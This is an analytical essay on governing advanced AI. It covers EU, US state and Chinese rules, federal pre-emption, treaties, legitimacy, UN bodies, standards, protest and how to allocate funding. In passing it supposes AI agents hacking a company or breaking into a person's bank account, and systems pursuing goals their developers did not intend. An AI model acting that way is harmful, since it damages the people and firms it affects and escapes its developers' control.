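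The omnibus tightened other rules, adding a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without outside approval, whereas the Commission needed the European Parliament and national governments to agree to the delay. Opponents had time to object, though they did not prevent it.

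### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, explain any important change to it within 30 days and report on each new model's risks before release. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

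Under the law, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a penalty that voluntary frameworks lack. However, vague wording still protects a company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law.

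### The fight over federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Technology companies want a single national rule. The CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about productivity and adoption.

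Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not produced a national rule to replace them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out different approaches. He opposes even a temporary freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Congress rejected the broadest version of pre-emption in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

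Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Political pressure has still had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Fiefia's frontier bill failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

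The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. As introduced, it would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of the California and New York laws. In November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would let more protective state laws stand. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were three days, for example, a state could keep a one-day deadline but not a 15-day one.

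Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal law will therefore probably need support from some Republican senators and the signature of Trump, who chose a voluntary accord with the developers in September.

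### Do the biggest companies gain from regulation?

Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026. Critics of such calls suspect that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. The worry has some basis, because many compliance costs are fixed. If following a law costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

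The thresholds in the American laws weaken this criticism. Most start-ups never train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from California's heaviest duties, so the largest developers bear most of the direct cost.

An established company might also want a national law because it would replace stricter state laws. A federal floor would leave those laws in place, so whether a company accepts one is better evidence of its motives than whether it says it wants regulation. A rule can still be good if a company supports it out of self-interest, as DuPont did with limits on CFCs.

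### China's rules have different aims

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. A company that offers a service to the Chinese public must keep illegal content out of its output and uphold "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on services that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing features before the deadline.

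These rules show that China can regulate its developers quickly. But they are mainly meant to maintain political control and social stability and to protect users from harm, and the 2023 measures exempt research that companies do not offer to the public. A developer could comply with all of these rules and still train a model that poses the dangers that most worry supporters of a treaty.

### Are national laws converging?

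Safety frameworks and incident reports allow a direct comparison of the EU, California and New York.

| | EU, for signatories of the code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | Large developers publish it and must follow it | Large developers publish it and must follow it |
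| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three require the largest developers to write down how they will manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to an official. Fiefia's failed Utah bill had the same two requirements, with a 15-day deadline and California's thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A company could write one framework that satisfied all of these laws. But the similarity is less impressive than it looks, because American legislators have borrowed heavily from California, and the European code and the state laws all build on frameworks that companies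 had already promised to write.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a penalty of up to €600 million in the EU, but about $1 million for a violation in California. The two also define incidents differently. Several of California's categories of critical incident require a death or an injury, so an agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone may fall outside them, whereas the EU code asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

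None of these laws sets its own limit on how dangerous a model may be. Legislators are converging on disclosure and procedure, where a country loses little by acting alone. New York's abandoned ban suggests that limits on release are much harder to pass. This record supports putting national law first for reporting and transparency, but it gives little reason to expect that separate national laws will together cap development.

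### How a treaty takes effect at home

A government that negotiated such a ceiling would usually still need domestic law to apply it to private developers. Baker notes that a treaty could impose duties on companies directly, but that this is less common and states would still do most of the enforcing.

Countries differ in how treaties become domestic law. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions that are clear enough to bind everyone take effect directly and override conflicting statutes. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes domestic law only when Parliament legislates. In the United States, courts apply some treaties directly but enforce others only after Congress passes legislation to implement them.

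An international obligation can bind a country without being enforceable in its courts, as the US Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Medellín v. Texas* shows. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens. The Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international duty to comply, but held that American courts did not have to enforce the ruling without an act of Congress. It also held that President Bush lacked the power to order state courts to comply, as he had done. A president who agreed on AI limits with China might similarly find that the agreement bound the United States under international law but did not legally bind American developers.

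Domestic law does not always have to come first. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the criminal law implementing it until October 1998. An 18-month gap may be tolerable for chemical weapons, but AI systems could change a great deal in that time.

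The 48-hour duty to report cross-border incidents would be hard for the United States to meet under current law. California gives developers up to 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours, and in both states the reports go to state agencies. The federal government could promise to warn China within two days of learning about an attack, but no federal law requires the developer to tell the federal government.

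## Who may legitimately set the rules, and through which channels?

A rule is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, apart from fear of punishment. A rule can work well even if its makers had no right to impose it on others. For example, American and Chinese officials could agree on a reporting duty that protected everyone without consulting the other governments whose networks were at risk. Legitimacy also matters in practice, because governments are more likely to evade rules they regard as imposed.

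### Three grounds of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the EU in the 1990s, distinguished two grounds of legitimacy. A decision may be legitimate because the people it affects had a say in it ("input") or because it serves them well ("output"). Vivien Schmidt later added a third ground, the procedure itself ("throughput"), which should let outsiders see who decided what, on what evidence, and how to hold the decision-makers to account.

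An institution can have some grounds for legitimacy without having others. Voters have almost no say over interest rates, but many accept an independent central bank because it publishes its reasoning and keeps inflation low.

| Instrument | Do those affected have a say? | Is the procedure fair and open? | Does the result serve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global treaty | Through their governments, if these take part | Much bargaining is private, but parliaments can examine the text before ratification | Could protect everyone, but compromise may weaken it |
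| National statute | Voters at home do, in a democracy; foreigners do not | Public debate and courts, where these are free | Good for the home public; may ignore harm abroad |
| Standards body | National institutes vote; industry supplies much of the expertise | Formal rules, but few outsiders can follow the work | Technically sound; may suit the firms that wrote it |
| Company policy | Managers and owners decide | The company chooses what to reveal | Can protect people quickly, while the company is willing |
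| US–China deal | Two governments | Probably secret | Could restrain most frontier developers, or protect the two powers' lead |

A democratic statute does best on the first two grounds, but only for people who live under it. Californians elect the legislators who regulate OpenAI, but a Kenyan would have no vote in California if an OpenAI agent broke into their bank. A treaty can include Kenya, but it represents governments rather than people. Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

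A US–China deal would come from two governments that rule only about a fifth of the world's people. Company policies do worst on the first two grounds, but OpenAI and Anthropic acted sooner than any legislature when they paused some of their work in 2026.

People who expect a catastrophe tend to give most weight to a rule's results. But nobody can check those results until the rule has been in force for some time, and anyone who wants to skip consultation can promise good ones.

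### Which countries take part?

The most cited evidence on representation comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's expert High-level Advisory Body on AI. It examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

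| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

The choice of initiatives affects both headline numbers. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all of them. The advisory body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. If it had included these UN texts, far fewer than 118 countries would have taken part in none of the initiatives. It also did not count a country as taking part merely because it belongs to the EU or the African Union.

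But the regional pattern is too strong to come from the sample alone. A country can endorse a text it did not help write, so the count may overstate how many countries shape the rules. The count is also two years old now and predates the New Delhi Declaration.

### What may the UN's panel and Dialogue do?

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted by consensus in August 2025, created two bodies that include every region. Neither body can make rules or deal with military AI.

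The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and write one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can therefore tell governments that safeguards are falling behind, but they cannot recommend a treaty or a statute.

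The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The co-chairs of the second meeting must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may reconsider both bodies at its session starting in September 2027, so they could be short-lived.

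The United States opposed the panel despite its modest powers. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and its representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The American objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's terms, since a panel that may not prescribe anything cannot regulate American companies. Like the earlier American refusal to sign the Paris summit statement, it makes more sense as opposition to what might follow.

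Governments also disagreed about how close they should be to the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to be able to guide the panel and to be more involved in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The dispute was between two grounds of legitimacy, a greater say for developing countries and a procedure that politicians could not influence.

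Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also criticize the panel's procedure in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's first report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. It also presents a broad consensus without showing where the 40 experts disagreed, and it relies heavily on developers' own evidence after warning against developers' self-assessment. Tucker and colleagues say these problems are not evidence of capture. Dignum supported creating the panel and sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

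### What did the first Dialogue produce?

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A co-chair said in the closing session that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states had registered, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The co-chairs' later summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, gives lower figures of just over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, perhaps because some people registered but did not attend. Participation was still far wider than in any of the seven earlier initiatives. However, Marianna Richardson, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, describes a closed meeting for delegates whom the organisers had reviewed beforehand.

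The main product was an 18-page summary, published on 8 September. In it, the co-chairs saw governments and others converging on four points, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists: AI has great promise as well as risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

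Governments agreed less on human rights than the co-chairs' summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, reviewed the written statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the one from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. The co-chairs wrote the summary, so a government that saw no agreement did not have to vote against it.

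Access to technology is a more promising topic, according to EJIL: Talk!, because it came up repeatedly and could lead to commitments. Governments already had this preference before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN process in which poorer countries have an equal say may therefore produce a fund for computing power sooner than a limit on training. Anyone who values the process mainly as a route to a safety treaty will probably have to bargain over access to technology.

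The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the wide membership that makes the process legitimate also makes agreement harder. The co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities in New York, whereas participants in Geneva only had to talk.

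### Who writes AI standards?

Standards committees produce detailed rules comparatively quickly. The UN advisory body counted 117 AI standards from three groups of standards organisations by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. It also found that the organisations had not agreed on definitions of common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency.

Each member country has one vote on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee, so the committee is more equal than a G7 meeting, but most countries are not members. The American standards institute runs the committee's secretariat, according to ISO. The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, calculated in early 2025 that just over half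 of the European committee members it could identify came from companies or consultancies.

National institutes pay dues to ISO and IEC, but expert time is likely to be the greater burden for a small country. Suppose an engineer who earns $60,000 a year spends a quarter of her time on drafts and makes two trips to meetings at $4,000 each. Her participation would cost $23,000 a year, and a country that wanted to follow five working groups would need five such people. These figures are invented, but a large AI developer would hardly notice an expense of that size, while a small ministry or charity might have to give up something else. Campaign groups can often join an international committee only as liaison organisations, which may comment on drafts but not vote on them.

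European standards bodies have tried to widen participation. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) goes to more than 250 people and explains what the committees are working on. A trade union can learn about a draft from the newsletter, but someone still has to pay for the union's expert to attend meetings. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* recommends that governments review the incentives for civil society and academics to take part.

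The case for paying them is stronger when a standard has more legal force. A voluntary format for incident reports needs little democratic backing, but a standard used to decide whether a company has complied with the AI Act needs more, because writing it is partly a legislature's work. Such a standard may also affect people outside Europe if developers apply it worldwide.

### Does state consent settle who may decide?

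Under international law, a state can be bound only by its own consent. The United States relies on this principle. An American official said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, Inquirer reported.

A state that can refuse international rules may still face risks that other states impose on it. Suppose one country can gain 50 by building a dangerous system that has a 1% chance of making every country in the world lose 1,000. Each country's expected loss is 10, so the builder still expects to come out ahead by 40, while 100 other countries together expect to lose 1,000. The builder doesn't need their permission, and if rules bind only the states that consent to them, it can veto any restriction on itself by refusing to sign the treaty.

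After the vote on the UN panel, Spain's representative said that AI makes countries so dependent on one another that none can build adequate rules alone, the United Nations reported. Countries outside an agreement can also lose out without being in any danger, for example if its members refuse to sell them advanced chips.

The argument from risk has its own weakness, because somebody has to estimate the 1%. A powerful government could claim that a rival's medical AI endangered the world and demand that it stop. This potential for abuse is a strong reason to have an independent panel whose methods others can check. It also makes the gaps that Tucker and colleagues found more serious than they would be in an ordinary report.

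A few states can already legally bind all the others through the UN Security Council, whose decisions UN members have agreed in advance to carry out. In 2004 the Council's 15 members used that power in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Some governments complained that the Council was legislating for countries that had no seat on it. The Council could also require all states to regulate large AI training runs, but the United States and China could each veto a text that limited them.

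### Could a few powers justly limit everyone else?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest test case, because it openly gives two groups of states different rights. Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. The others agreed not to acquire any, in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

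Defenders of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can appeal to all three grounds. States chose to join and may leave with three months' notice. They review the treaty together every five years. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than many people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although scholars dispute how much of the credit the treaty deserves.

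India never accepted the bargain. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, after India had tested nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed, and several are modernising their arsenals. Consent was not always free, since the United States put heavy pressure on allies such as South Korea to give up their weapons programmes. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the countries without weapons gave up their best chance to demand disarmament in return for renewal.

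In my reading of this record, the bargain was defensible on its own terms as a temporary arrangement, but it has become harder to defend the longer the nuclear powers have kept their privilege.

A similar arrangement for AI would be even weaker if the United States and China kept building the systems they denied to others, because their own developers are the main source of the danger. If both countries accepted the same limit, the arrangement would be stronger, since most other countries would gain safety and give up little that they could otherwise do soon.

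Limits that apply equally to every country can still preserve existing inequalities, because a country that has no frontier developers today would lose the chance to overtake those that do. The nuclear record suggests that such a country could reasonably ask in return for a fixed date on which the limits lapse unless the parties renew them, a share in the benefits backed by a budget, and inspections that apply to the strongest members first.

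Legitimacy also depends on how the rules are enforced. Refusing to sell chips to a state outside the rules withholds something it had no clear right to. Sanctions put pressure on its whole population. Attacking its data centres would generally be illegal under the UN Charter unless the attack was in self-defence or approved by the Security Council, even if the attackers sincerely feared the project.

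### What may private people do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, has warned for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. When critics accused him of inciting violence, he replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, and that individuals should not use violence.

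The argument against violence is partly practical, and it holds even if the danger is as great as he thinks. Many companies in several countries are building advanced AI, so an attack on one laboratory or its staff would leave the others running. Only government limits on every developer could work, and violence would make them less likely by turning the public and officials against the people calling for them.

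People can know in advance what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it. Someone who attacks a researcher gives the victim no such protection and acts on a private judgement that nobody has checked. If certainty were enough to justify violence, it would also justify violence by people who were certain but wrong.

The many legitimate alternatives to violence include protest, which gives a voice to people who cannot vote where AI developers are based. The Manushya Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that people who resist and organise, rather than UN reports, will solve the world's problems. Protesters sometimes break minor laws, for example by blocking an office entrance. The philosopher John Rawls thought such civil disobedience could be justified in a nearly just society if it was public and non-violent, and if the protesters accepted the legal consequences, because they would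 then be appealing to the majority instead of coercing it.

Employees have knowledge that outsiders lack. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let workers raise concerns about risks without retaliation. California's frontier AI law now legally protects some workers who raise such concerns.

Refusing to work can have a more direct effect. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. The staff had changed the company's conduct for several years, but they had no more power than anyone else to enforce its promise.

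A refusal can also backfire if the most cautious people leave and less cautious ones replace them. Engineers are not representative of the public, so their objections are better grounds for an investigation than for a final decision.

### What do polls show?

Campaigners often claim that the public is on their side. Surveys from 2025 support them up to a point:

- The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. When asked which forms of regulation they wanted for AI, about three-quarters favoured international laws.
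- The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.
- The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

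The wording limits what these results can show. "International laws" could mean a treaty with inspectors or a statement of principles, and the question did not mention any drawbacks. Someone who says yes might change their mind if the law slowed medical research or China stayed out. The American figure combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want a permanent ban. The institute that commissioned the survey also campaigns for a halt.

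Pew's question is closer to the choice governments face. Its results suggest that people in much of the world would at first have little trust in an agreement between the United States and China alone. But respondents judged each government separately, and they might trust the two rivals more if each could inspect the other.

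## How should limited effort be divided among the instruments?

Polls show which rules people say they want, but a foundation, ministry or campaign group with a fixed budget must still decide where its next year of work would make the most difference. As in the earlier example of the foundation officer, the value of that work is how much it raises an instrument's chance of adoption, multiplied by the instrument's effect, measured here as the share of the risk from advanced AI that it would remove.

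### An illustrative calculation

In this example, an organisation can spend its budget on either a treaty or a testing standard. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Increase in the chance of adoption | Share of risk removed if adopted | Expected share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.5 percentage points | 60% | 0.3 points |
| Standard | 10 percentage points | 2% | 0.2 points |

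Spending on the treaty reduces the risk of a catastrophe more, although the same money raises the standard's chance of adoption twenty times as much as the treaty's. Both reductions are small. If the risk were 10%, the treaty work would reduce it to 9.97%.

The two options tie when the treaty work adds about 0.33 points to the treaty's chance, because 60% of 0.33 is 0.2, the value of work on the standard. The treaty is the better choice for someone who expects to add 0.4 points, and the standard is better for someone who expects to add 0.3. Nobody can estimate the effect of a year's campaigning that precisely, and 0.05 points would be as easy to defend as 0.5. The figures for the standard are no more certain. If it removed 4% of the risk instead of 2%, work on it would be worth 0.4 points and would beat the treaty.

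The organisation could also split its money. Suppose the first half of the budget would add 0.4 points to the treaty's chance and the second half only 0.1, while the same halves would add 7 points and 3 to the standard's. Spending half on each would then remove 0.24 plus 0.14, or 0.38 points, more than spending the whole budget on either one. Where returns fall like this, a funder should look for work that others have neglected, even on an instrument the funder thinks less important.

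### What would change the ranking?

The calculation so far treats the two instruments as independent, but an adopted standard could make a treaty easier to reach or reduce the pressure for one.

If adopting the standard made the treaty 3 percentage points more likely, raising the standard's chance of adoption by 10 points would raise the treaty's chance by 0.3 points. That would reduce risk by another 0.18 points, for a total of 0.38. Work on the standard reduces risk more than work on the treaty once adoption raises the treaty's chance by more than about 1.7 points. If adoption instead made the treaty 3 points less likely, the same work on the standard would reduce risk by only 0.02 points. If it lowered the treaty's chance by more than about 3.3 points, the work would increase risk.

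The better choice also depends on timing. This example assumes that the treaty would take six years to come into effect and the standard one year, and that neither can reduce risk before then. If the danger is spread evenly over the next ten years, the treaty covers four of them and the standard nine. Their values fall to 0.12 and 0.18 points, so the standard is the better choice. If the danger is spread over thirty years, the values are 0.24 and 0.19 points, which favors the treaty. The two are equal if the danger is spread over sixteen years.

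People who expect superintelligence soon often draw the opposite conclusion and want a treaty at once. This is consistent if they think governments could act much faster. A deal between the United States and China that took two years would be worth 0.24 points even if all the danger fell within ten years. A short deadline is therefore a reason to prefer fast instruments, and whether those are soft or binding depends on how quickly the two governments could agree.

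### A treaty now, or a framework first?

In November 2026 about a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that the organisers, a movement called Stop The AI Race, also announced rallies in about twenty cities and wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate at their Shenzhen meeting. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told the crowd that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, OpenAI or China would move ahead.

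The protesters' model was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to stop the two leaders themselves, which is much harder to ask of them. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about the practical side. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

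Supporters of pressing for a treaty now can accept that the odds are poor, because in the example above they need to raise them by only a third of a percentage point. But a failed attempt uses up political attention, and Leicht thinks many current proposals fit a political mood that will not last. These proposals assume a long period of institution-building in a world whose leaders have only partly noticed how fast AI is moving.

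A framework convention would require less of governments at the start. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a global one that would begin with general duties and add detailed protocols as governments learned more about AI. It would be separate from the Council of Europe's convention, which they criticise for its exemptions and because other states can join only if all the parties agree.

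Villalobos and Maas think this could prevent a split between an American-led agreement on model safety and a Chinese-led one on sharing the benefits of AI, since one convention would cover both subjects. It would also avoid fixing detailed rules too early. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a rushed text on one issue could shape the law for decades.

They acknowledge two serious drawbacks. Some governments would treat the vague duties as all they had to do, and the protocols might take many years. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after its parent climate convention, and the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety ten years after the convention on biodiversity, but the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the ozone convention. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück points out that governments often choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and the deadlock remains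 when they negotiate the protocols.

They propose a hybrid in which the convention itself would contain detailed, verifiable duties on any issue where states already agreed, and would leave only the disputed issues for later. It would list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to members' markets depend on meeting safety standards. For the detailed duties, they suggest prohibiting some very advanced systems, such as those that can plan far ahead or might pursue goals their developers did not intend.

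That suggestion weakens the case for the hybrid, because governments have not shown that they agree on a ban. Villalobos and Maas cite, among other evidence of agreement, General Assembly resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for those words without accepting any limit on what its companies build. A hybrid convention that included the ban would face nearly as much resistance as a treaty would now. If the ban were left out, the convention would differ from an ordinary framework only in having better deadlines.

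### Can overlapping institutions do the work?

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority, to govern AI, rather than a single treaty or organisation. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, funds, and coalitions of cities and companies. For AI, Klein and Patrick want institutions to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security.

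They give three reasons for preferring this arrangement:

- Different bodies can make progress on different problems at the same time.
- Governments can choose the members to suit the issue. All states might join a scientific panel, for example, while a few with the necessary expertise work on testing.
- Cooperation can begin without a treaty, which Klein and Patrick think will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

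The same freedom lets governments leave gaps, duplicate each other's work or take a dispute to whichever forum suits them. Klein and Patrick point to cyberspace as a warning, where discord among the major powers left governance extremely fragmented. They suggest agreeing on shared principles early and including rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to the first AI safety summit.

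Events since then fit both the forecast and the warning. New bodies have multiplied, but several follow the division between Washington and Beijing. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

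This strategy takes little to start, because governments and charities can add to institutions that already exist. It has the same weakness as the standard in the example. Many small measures may each be easy to adopt but together leave the largest risk unaddressed, because no member of the complex has to take responsibility for it.

### Should governments prepare for a crisis?

Leicht thinks that broad agreements made in advance are almost hopeless, and that governments will act on AI only when events force them to. He expects a series of narrow deals, perhaps one in response to cyberattacks or engineered pathogens and another after a dangerous system spreads to a rogue state. Leaders would make these deals in emergency meetings, with hastily assembled advisers and little time to design institutions.

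He therefore wants researchers to write proposals now and keep them "in the drawer". Each should be short, use the language of the officials who would apply it, and be divided into parts that negotiators could adopt separately at two in the morning. He also wants experts to brief governments that could host or mediate talks, such as those of Switzerland, Qatar and India. He cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because leaders under pressure to punish Germany sidelined their experts and made mistakes that destabilised Europe for decades.

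Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House support a similar strategy with three case studies. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on banks' capital. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. A researcher stopped its spread that evening by registering a web address, but the attack still cost Britain's health service £92 million. The COVID-19 pandemic caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, many more than official figures record, but produced few lasting international institutions or rules.

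Wilkinson and colleagues identify four conditions that separate the useful responses from the poor one:

| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the major powers share | Banks failed in all major economies at once | Random and worldwide | Worldwide, but governments blamed each other |
| Agreement on the cause | Experts understood how panic spread between banks | A known software flaw | Disputed origins and politicised science |
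| Institutions already in place | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | A new British cyber centre; no international body in charge | A weakened WHO without enforcement powers |
| Someone with accepted authority to act | Central banks and finance ministries | Technical experts in Britain | Mostly separate national governments |
| Result | New international rules and bodies | Reform in Britain, little internationally | Little durable international reform |

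Only the financial crisis met all four conditions, so the evidence that the full combination works comes from one case. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases for their variety and did not look for crises that met every condition but still produced no reforms. They also note that people dispute how well the financial reforms worked, and that poorer countries had little influence over rules that affected them.

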